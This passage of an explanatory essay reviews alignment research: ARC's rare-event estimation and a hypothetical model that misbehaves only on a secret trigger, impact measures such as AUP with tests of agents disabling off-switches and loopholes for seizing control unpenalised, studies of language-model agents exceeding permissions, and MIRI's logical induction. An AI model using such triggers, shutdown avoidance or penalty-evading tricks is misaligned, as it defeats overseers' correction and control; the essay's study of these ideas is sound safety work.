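Even a perfect estimate of the risk might not be enough. Christiano had imagined a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. The chance that a random test input contains them is astronomically small, so the estimated risk would be too, and training the model to reduce it would probably leave its plan to misbehave intact. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepted this and believed that a more sophisticated version of the method would have to solve the problem.

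In reply to the critique, an ARC researcher said that a formal framework for such explanations would probably be useful even if the larger plan failed, as long as it worked convincingly on neural networks. The researcher had hoped to deal with facts about real-world data later, but came to agree with Matolcsi that no realistic safety application could avoid them.

Matolcsi worried less about all these obstacles than about the fact that nobody knew what any of the planned algorithms would look like. ARC then chose a goal that it could test.

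### Competing with sampling

Researchers usually estimate how often a model does something by running it on many random inputs and counting. The error shrinks slowly as they add runs, and the method reveals almost nothing about events so rare that they are unlikely to occur in any of the runs. In November 2025, ARC reported that it had reorganised its research around outperforming this method. Before that, it had no benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough.

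Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions are all met, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating the probability of catastrophe by counting how often it happens would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who could see from the model's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million runs in total.

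ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For example, a network might take 20 yes-or-no inputs, which gives about a million possible combinations. A rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of zero, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 random combinations tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would count those 100 ones, keep zero for all the other combinations and report about 0.0001. This caution has a purpose, even though the estimate looks perverse, because a deceptive model also behaves well on every input its testers try. To conclude that the average is 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

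ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator can be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, provided it has a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the network itself. ARC requires the explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that it can't simply contain the answer. In a more practical version of the conjecture, a program builds the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. This would roughly double the computation developers need, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

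By late 2025, ARC had methods that were competitive with sampling on several mathematical problems with random elements, and it believed it had one for random multilayer perceptrons. These are simple neural networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They are untrained, so their connection strengths are still at their random starting values.

For example, suppose a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. Neurons in the next layer add up many such outputs, and in a wide network these sums again roughly follow a bell curve, so the calculation can continue layer by layer.

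A rough approximation is not accurate enough for a good estimate, so the method also tracks cumulants, which are numbers that summarise the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how much quantities vary and move together, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n neurons per layer, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as n grows.

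Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published the full method, with proofs and experiments, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They proved that, for networks of fixed depth, its advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width, provided the neurons' output functions are polynomials and the target error is small enough. In tests on networks with 256 neurons per layer, their best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants were less efficient than sampling.

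The method did particularly well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of a four-layer network, it estimated the probability of events as rare as one in 570,000 to within 30%. Sampling with that much computation would usually produce no such event. The method outperformed all the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times too rare for sampling to detect. This is a clear improvement on the 2024 experiments, but those used trained language models.

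Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to copy a random one. The small network learned well, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggested this was because their guarantees hold only for random networks, and a network stops being random as it learns.

### Trained networks are still out of reach

Training gives a network structure that its random starting point lacked, and any misalignment would be in that structure. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026, shows how hard the step from random to trained networks is. One family of these networks learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

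The smallest of the three networks ARC described has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. ARC deduced from a handful of calculations on the parameters that this network makes a mistake on about one list in 13,000. Establishing that by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples. For a network with 32 parameters that handles lists of three numbers, ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and believed it more or less fully understood the network.

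A third network has 432 parameters, compared with billions or more in large language models, and answers correctly about 95.3% of the time on lists of ten. ARC found that some of its 16 neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one entry left out. But most of the other neurons have too many strong connections to separate in this way, and ARC could not turn its findings into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough", in ARC's words, and fully understanding the network would be harder still.

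ARC hopes to get there by starting with a random network, for which its methods work, and updating the explanation at each step of training. It has a theoretical reason for following the training process instead of just examining the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what someone could learn by running it. If a network's parameters were scrambled like that, only a record of how they came about would help explain the network.

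*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by an ARC researcher and published in mid-2026, reports that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into something an estimator could use. The researcher wrote that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

The first step is also unfinished, because the methods break down as random networks get deeper. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve on them for networks with eight hidden layers, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Contestants can use any method and as much AI help as they like. ARC says people or AI systems now seem able to make progress on some of its core problems by steadily improving a measurable score. That was not true of ELK in 2022, when a person had to think of a counterexample to each proposal.

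According to ARC's mid-2026 account, mechanistic anomaly detection, the idea that had replaced the honest reporter, is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". ARC has not refuted the idea, but nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture. The researcher could not begin to say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, although many colleagues still thought it possible.

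### Christiano's odds

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, planning to spend the next six months mainly on this research. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup if they do.

Christiano described the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely to be right. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have generally managed to explain the patterns they discover by hand, and ARC hopes that the automated search that produces a network's abilities could also find explanations for them. He put the odds of this at "less than 50-50".

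Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions that sampling can't. He estimated that the next few years of work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thought this justified the gamble because few other projects would reduce the risk as much.

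In 2021 he had put the chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%. Comparing the two figures can't show whether he lost confidence, because the earlier one was the chance that a solution exists and the later one is the chance that ARC will finish a larger programme in time.

Success would not immediately answer the question about the diamond either. Christiano said he had ideas about how an explanation could refer to an actual diamond rather than to whatever makes cameras show one, but that they were "far from a complete story". He thinks ARC could get most of what it needs from questions about things people can observe, such as the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. That chance should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model can ensure that no investigation would ever reveal the attempt.

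A failure of ARC's new approach would at least be easier to recognize than a failure of the old one. Christiano expects that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months of his post, between February and August 2027. When he wrote the post, ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and he said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC's blog had announced no such result by 12 November 2026.

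## Why did the people who built impact measures stop working on them?

Impact measures passed most of the tests their inventors set for them. The two best-known versions came from Victoria Krakovna's team at DeepMind and from Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University. Both researchers had moved on by 2022 because they had come to doubt that impact measures would help much with powerful AI, not because an experiment had failed. Turner admitted that he had no specific new objection when he changed his mind.

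### Penalising big changes

Designers can easily reward a cleaning robot for a clean floor, but they can't list everything it should leave alone. A robot trained only on that reward may knock over a vase to save a second. Turner hoped it would be easier to recognise and penalise actions that are obviously a big deal. A robot with a roughly right goal and a penalty for anything drastic could still do useful work, and its designers could correct the goal before it did serious damage.

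Simply forbidding irreversible changes would go too far. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither can undo the damage, but only the first could have done its job without it. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

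total reward = r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β (beta) sets how heavily that change is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty is small enough that the agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, but large enough that it won't break the vase to save a second by walking through it.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measured d by how many situations the agent can no longer bring about:

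d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over every state x in S, the set of all |S| possible states. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. It is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to x if it heads there as efficiently as it can, and γ (gamma) is a number no greater than one. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. If γ is 1, reachability is the agent's chance of ever getting to x. The maximum with zero makes the penalty count losses in reachability and ignore gains.

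If a room holds three vases, each either intact or broken, it has eight possible states, ignoring the robot's position. From the baseline with three intact vases, the robot can reach all eight. With γ set to 1, breaking one vase puts four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a penalty of 0.875. An older method penalised the agent only for losing the ability to return to the baseline, so it gave the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases. Once the robot had broken one vase, that penalty did nothing to discourage it from breaking the others.

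### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In one test world that Krakovna and colleagues built, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once the customer eats it, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, a behavior researchers call interference.

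An alternative is to compare the world with how it would have turned out if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent now leaves it alone. But this baseline causes a different problem, called offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

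Turner's solution was the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, it stays safe if the agent does nothing, so there is no penalty left to avoid. But a vase placed on the belt is still intact one step later, so to catch delayed effects, the agent has to simulate what happens over several more steps if it acts and if it does nothing.

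Even this baseline has a problem that Krakovna and colleagues could not solve. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing means crashing. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. A better default would be to keep following the road, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

### Attainable utility preservation

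Turner proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) in 2018. He thought that an event matters to people because it changes their ability to get what they want, and that physical change is often beside the point. A bomb that explodes in an empty desert moves a lot of sand and bothers nobody. AUP therefore penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, gave this formula:

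R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the expected total reward for auxiliary goal i, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Dividing by Scale makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent is.

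As an example, suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel and there is a vase on the shortest route. Its auxiliary goals are to put the vase on a windowsill and to reach a charging point. For simplicity, treat each route as a single action:

| Action | Task reward | Q for the windowsill goal | Q for the charging goal | Penalty ÷ Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Go through the vase | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
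| Go round the vase | 0.9 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 0.04 |

Going through the vase changes the two values by 6 and 0.5, and Scale is 6 + 4 = 10, so the scaled penalty is 6.5 / 10 = 0.65. If λ is 1, that route scores 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 and the detour scores 0.9 − 0.04 = 0.86, so the robot takes the detour. If λ is 0.1, the route through the vase scores 0.935 and the detour scores 0.896, so the robot breaks the vase. If λ is above 22.5, even the detour scores less than zero, and the robot stays where it is. Turner planned to start with a heavy penalty and lower it until the agent did something useful.

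AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because Turner wanted people to be able to switch the agent off. If people are about to switch it off and it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any goal. Disabling the switch therefore greatly increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore that increase. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

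### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five tiny grid worlds, each of which tempted the agent into a different mistake:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck.
- Damage: bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- Correction: disabling an off-switch before it shuts the agent down.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
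- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The auxiliary goals were random. Each of 30 functions assigned every state of the grid a number between 0 and 1, with no information about crates or people. The researchers compared AUP with relative reachability, with an agent that had no penalty, and with versions of AUP that changed one design choice at a time:

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
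|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

These results are better evidence about the design choices than about the advantage of goals over states. Relative reachability penalised only losses and used a baseline in which the agent had never acted, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's design choices. In Krakovna's experiments, both measures avoided interference and offsetting with the stepwise baseline.

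AUP's practical advantage was that it needed less computation than relative reachability. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with 1,000 states needs a million comparisons. AUP needs one value function per auxiliary goal, and five random goals were enough to protect the crate in the Options world. The researchers attributed this to most goals depending on the same options, so that an agent that keeps its options open for a few goals also does so for many others. If the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, they would have expected to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that protected the crate.

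The winning agent had a perfect simulator of its world. A version that learned by trial and error, without a simulator, failed the Correction test because it could compare only one step at a time. Disabling the switch immediately looked much like waiting one step and then disabling it, so the penalty was too small to stop the agent.

### SafeLife

An obvious weakness of this evidence was that it came from small grids. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a video game based on the Game of Life, the grid of living and dying cells that also appeared in the ELK counterexamples. An agent moves around a large grid and earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns get in its way, and damaging them doesn't affect the score. *SafeLife 1.0* said that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could use them in such large, changing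 environments.

Six months later, Turner had AUP working there. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used only one auxiliary goal, and nobody chose its content. They recorded what the agent saw as it moved at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a small network to compress each view into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to maximise that number. In the last 3.9 million, it learned the real task with a penalty for changing its ability to maximise the number.

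For comparison, the researchers trained agents without a penalty using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. They also tried a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value, and a version of AUP whose auxiliary reward was a random combination of pixels. They ran all of these on four tasks and measured side effects by how much the green patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent. Here is how AUP compared with PPO:

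| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% of PPO's | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% of PPO's | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% of PPO's | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% of PPO's | similar |

The simple penalty protected green cells better than AUP did in two of the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, though the agent trained with it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, that agent usually wandered about and earned nothing. AUP has an advantage in such a world because it penalises changes roughly in proportion to how hard they are to reverse, so an agent can move a crate and put it back with only a small penalty.

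The random-pixel version did little on three tasks, but in the world where new cells appear at random, it matched AUP's reward and cut side effects by 48%. Even a nearly arbitrary goal can therefore sometimes make an agent cautious.

Turner and colleagues also reported weaknesses. They tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, and the results depended on which levels were randomly generated. Above a certain penalty weight, the agent stopped moving. Adding auxiliary goals had helped in the small grids, but with four or eight of them the agent did worse, and nobody knew why. In further tests with different settings, including an unlimited supply of new levels, even the worst AUP configuration caused fewer side effects than PPO.

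The method's success in a video game met the main demand that sceptics could test at the time, which was that it work outside toy worlds. But everything that matters in a video game is visible on the screen, and the objections that worried people most were about the real world.

### Helpers and loopholes

AUP measures what the agent itself can do, so an agent might avoid the penalty by having something else act for it. In the discussion of Turner's 2018 proposal, one commenter imagined an agent that switches off its sensors for an hour while a helper kills everyone and replaces them with robots that behave as the people would have. If the auxiliary goals concern only what the agent observes or how people behave, the agent's ability to achieve them would barely change, so it would incur little or no penalty.

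Another commenter described a trap that an agent could set for itself to avoid the penalty. Suppose the agent could seize control of the world with 100 steps of work. Each step would normally be penalized, because it would leave the agent closer to control than doing nothing would. So the agent first builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it does nothing at least once in the next 100 steps. If it now does nothing for one step, it still has 100 steps of work ahead. If it works instead, it has 99 steps of work plus a one-step delay, which also makes 100. The two options look equally good for every auxiliary goal, so the measured impact of each step towards taking over is zero.

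As a partial answer to tricks like these, Turner proposed penalising any action that does not itself make the agent's main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Building the device would be penalised because its only purpose is to fool the penalty. But the rule works only if actions are small enough to judge one by one, since an action as broad as "go to the shop and buy food" could conceal a trick. Turner also thought the rule might be too strict, though he preferred that to its being too lax.

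Patches like this did not reassure critics. One told Turner that unless his measure captured the underlying idea of impact, it would be little comfort even if nobody could find a disaster it would miss. The exchange resembles the builder-breaker game at ARC, except that Turner could also point to agents that behaved well.

### The 2019 discussion

In 2019 Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner because he approved of how Turner worked, although he thought work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment. Other researchers had told him the same. Turner responded by asking other researchers for their *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* and promised to use the comments to understand the objections rather than argue with them.

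Several people answered that a penalty can't be both useful and independent of human values. Turning on any computer that does important work will change air currents, and therefore next month's weather, who meets whom and which children are born. These are huge impacts by a purely physical standard, but people ignore them because they care about other things. A useful measure would therefore have to represent the world roughly as people do. One participant suspected that teaching a machine to do this would require so much human input that developers might as well teach it human values directly instead.

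Krakovna shared much of this concern. She thought that with random auxiliary goals, the penalty in the real world would mostly protect particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent that can't see air molecules would avoid this problem, but it might also miss a poisonous gas. She thought the measure could depend on values, as long as it was easier to specify than everything people want. Developers might choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about, or infer some of them from how people have already arranged the world. For example, an intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking round it.

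She also worried about butterfly effects. Any action may have huge and unpredictable consequences, so people hold each other responsible only for the predictable ones. But an agent that wasn't penalized for unpredictable effects might learn to cause them on purpose. The easiest remedy she could see was to limit the agent's ability to predict the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

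Rohin Shah had raised a more general problem in his newsletter on alignment research. He wanted a measure that was independent of human values, prevented every catastrophe, and still let the agent do useful things. Impact measures were aimed at the first two goals, and he expected a strong trade-off with the third. For example, if an agent can earn a reward of at most 1 and every action carries a penalty of 1.01, the agent will avoid causing a catastrophe by doing nothing at all, including anything useful.

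Krakovna thought the best way to find out whether these problems were fatal was to try the measures in something richer than a grid world, such as Atari games. SafeLife was that kind of test, and AUP did well. But the result could not settle the question of values. The auxiliary goal came from pictures of the game board, and the game's designers had already decided what would appear there, so there was nothing like air molecules for the penalty to protect by mistake.

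AUP had already impressed some doubters before the SafeLife study. One reviewer of the 2018 proposal wrote that Turner had taken impact measures much further than the reviewer had thought possible, and took this as a lesson to be less confident. Another had never expected the field to make as much progress as it did with AUP. Habryka recommended Turner's later essay series, *Reframing Impact*, to readers of the forum where it appeared and wrote that he "really liked this sequence".

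By the end of the series, Turner himself was not excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, though he gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, provided the agents were less capable than people. He thought a company in a hurry would be tempted to weaken or remove the penalty, and that one company doing so could be enough for a disaster. He also did not see how limiting each agent would help if many of them together gradually pushed the world in a bad direction. He valued the research mainly for deconfusion, meaning that it helped people think clearly about concepts like "impact" and "power".

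### The verdicts of 2022

Turner's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, still presented AUP as a method that produced "conservative, effective behavior", even with random auxiliary goals. But around the same time, in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking). He remained delighted that protecting one random goal could make an agent cautious in a complicated game.

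He also wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures "way earlier". He had continued partly because the problems were familiar and had clear boundaries, and because proving new theorems felt good. In 2019 a colleague had advised him to draw up a complete picture of the alignment problem and see where each piece belonged. He put it off, telling himself he should read more papers first.

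Enthusiasm for a new theory finally changed Turner's mind. Quintin Pope showed it to him early in 2022. It was based on how people come to have values, and Turner gave it about a 5% chance of leading directly and fairly quickly to a solution. As he grew more hopeful about alignment in general, he became more pessimistic about older approaches, including AUP, ELK and iterated amplification. This puzzled him, because his new understanding "didn't seem to present any specific objections" to them. He suspected that he had been clinging to the thought that they might work, and could admit his doubts only once he had another reason for hope.

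This admission makes Turner's verdict weaker evidence against impact measures than it first appears. He had not found a counterexample or seen an experiment fail, and most of the objections had been public since 2019. A 5% chance for a rival theory is also not an argument against AUP. His account does explain why he continued for so long despite doubting that anyone would use the results. It gives much more support to the conclusion that his time was better spent elsewhere than to the conclusion that impact measures can't work.

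Krakovna agreed that impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)" and said she had also moved on. Her agreement carries some weight because she had built the main rival to AUP and had no stake in Pope's theory. But she asked Turner why he had included his mathematical work on why AI agents tend to seek power among the research he should have stopped sooner. Turner answered that he could not imagine anyone looking back and saying that alignment might have gone unsolved without it. Krakovna thought it plausible that someone would, because other researchers might build on the work to design systems that don't seek power. She had also often used it to explain the danger of power-seeking to colleagues at DeepMind.

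Turner later made a more specific objection to AUP, which puts the penalty into the reward function on the assumption that the agent will try to maximise that function. He now says this misunderstands training. In his view, a reward strengthens whatever processes in a network produced the rewarded behaviour, and the network may not end up pursuing reward as its goal. A penalty for gaining power might still make an agent more cautious during training, but proofs about agents that perfectly maximise the reward function would be little help in predicting what a trained network will do.

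### Overtaken by language models

In October 2024 Turner gave a reason closer to the "overtaken" verdict. When he worked on AUP, he had expected a longer road to AGI, through robots and agents that learned by trial and error in simulated games. AI instead took what he saw as a friendlier path, by learning language and the concepts that come with it. His old examples now seemed quaint to him. He could easily imagine a robot breaking a vase because it was clumsy or failed to predict what would happen, but he found it hard to imagine one that understands that its owner wants a clean room and still takes the request so literally that it breaks the vases.

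He said AUP might still help train language-model agents one day to check with people before taking drastic actions. But he added that simply asking the agents to check might be enough.

Language models clearly still have the side-effect problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent did something it had no permission to do, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the instructions were ambiguous and averaged 8.4% on the other kinds of task. Models that completed similar numbers of tasks differed almost fivefold in how often they overstepped. But many of these errors come from misjudging what the user meant, and a penalty on large changes would not necessarily prevent them, because a mistake such as emailing the wrong person changes the world very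 little.

Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by evaluating finished agents, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which traces the question back to Krakovna's work. Some newer safeguards use reversibility again, in a much simpler form. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which also cites relative reachability, classifies agents' actions by whether anyone can reverse them. *POLAR* (2026) scores each tool use between 0 and 1. Actions that another tool can fully undo score high, those that people can only partly make up for score lower, and those that permanently use something up or have effects outside the system score 0. These methods don't need to compute every reachable state because someone has already described what each tool does and how to undo it.

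The closest descendant of AUP is a method from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They identified three practical problems with the original. It needs the best possible value function for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it can't guarantee how often the agent will do harm. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models:

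Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

Here q_i(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is a cautious default action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each step, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm people will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, one harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and one harmless action lowers it by 0.05η, so λ stays level on average when one action in 20 is harmful. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed α, provided that the default action is always safe and the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it.

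They tested the method on 300 real programming problems. A coding agent wrote three solutions to each, and the most thorough one had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate security flaw. With the target for accepting flawed solutions set at 5%, the system accepted them in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the most cautious solution solved 12.0%. With no penalty, the system solved 29.0% but accepted flawed code 55.0% of the time. The penalty therefore cut the number of problems solved by about half, which is the kind of trade-off Shah had predicted. The trade-off was much smaller in a text-based adventure game, where one setting cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

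The new method uses AUP's arithmetic but is no longer independent of human values, because its overseers are models that already encode a good deal about what people want. That largely avoids the problem of air molecules, but the method no longer serves AUP's original purpose. Turner wanted to stop a powerful agent from causing even one catastrophe, while Overman and Bayati control an average and acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare disasters. Their controller also has to observe harm before it can correct for it, and a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to make the correction.

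## Why did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute declare its own research directions a failure?

In December 2020, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up on research whose technical details they had kept private. They said that they had lost hope and were moving too slowly, but they did not know whether the idea, their own work or the difficulty of the problem was to blame. Outsiders can check Turner's judgement of impact measures by reading his papers and rerunning his experiments, but they cannot check MIRI's 2020 judgement in this way. That judgement did not cover MIRI's older, published work on the mathematics of idealised agents, which MIRI dropped separately in 2024 and other researchers have continued.

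### Two lines of research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, by an outside reviewer, described this work as trying to develop the correct way of thinking about agents by spotting where current models fail.

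Textbook theories of rational choice imagine an agent that stands outside its environment and knows everything its beliefs imply. A real AI system would be part of the world it reasons about, would be much smaller than that world, and would have to reason about itself. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that solving the problems this creates would not directly tell anyone how to build a safe system. He wanted deconfusion, so that later developers could at least state the alignment problem precisely. Yudkowsky compared the situation to trying to land on the Moon before anyone understood calculus or Newtonian mechanics.

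The second line of research began in 2017 and grew out of ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Its most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, that would produce systems people could understand and align from the start. The researchers also wanted to test some of the deeper alignment problems in software. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, and recruited engineers, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. Soares did not expect the new methods to classify pictures of cats any time soon, but he wrote in November 2018 that "none of us expect this research to die soon."

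### What logical induction guarantees

Logical induction is a good example of what agent foundations produced. Mathematicians often have evidence for a conjecture before anyone proves it, but probability theory can't account for that evidence. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. Since "1 + 1 = 2" implies every mathematical truth, a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2, including theorems that nobody has proved yet.

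*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Every day, a slow process such as a community of mathematicians proves more statements, and computer programs called traders buy and sell shares. A trader exploits the market if, across every combination of truth values that the proofs so far leave open, its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

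Take, for example, the claims that the 1,000th digit of pi is a 7, that the 1,001st is a 7, and so on. Suppose about one in ten is true and no fast method can predict which. If the price of a share stayed at 8 cents, a trader could keep buying and collect $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 2 cents a share. After 10,000 shares it would be about $200 ahead, and its profits would keep growing without limit. It could limit its risk by waiting for old shares to settle before buying new ones. The price therefore can't stay at 8 cents, and it can't stay at 12 cents either, because a trader could profit by selling, so it has to approach 10 cents.

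The same reasoning applies to patterns among theorems. If a polynomial-time program can list statements that all turn out to be provable, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, often long before anyone could prove it. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) gave the example of a mathematician like Ramanujan, whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. A logical inductor would learn to assign a high probability to the next conjecture.

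Reasoning about oneself can lead to paradox. Suppose traders can bet on the statement "this statement's price is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and everyone should buy, but otherwise it is false and everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues solved this by requiring each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so that at some price between buying and selling, the trader does neither. The prices of a series of such statements end up extremely close to 50 cents, and no fast method can tell which side of 50 cents the next one will fall on.

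Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet their criterion, but called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, it doesn't choose which questions to work on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that might take.

Most of the work of building a safe system therefore remains. A logical inductor has no goals and takes no actions, and a theory of how to judge unproved theorems does not explain how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A guarantee that errors will eventually disappear also allows any number of serious errors first. MIRI hoped the work would help indirectly. For example, an AI system learning a person's preferences should not conclude from a losing chess move that the person wanted to lose. A model of reasoners who have not worked out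 everything their beliefs imply might help it avoid that mistake.

Outsiders could at least examine the result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson soon summarised the 130-page paper in a blog post, *Stuff That's Happened*.

### What MIRI said had failed

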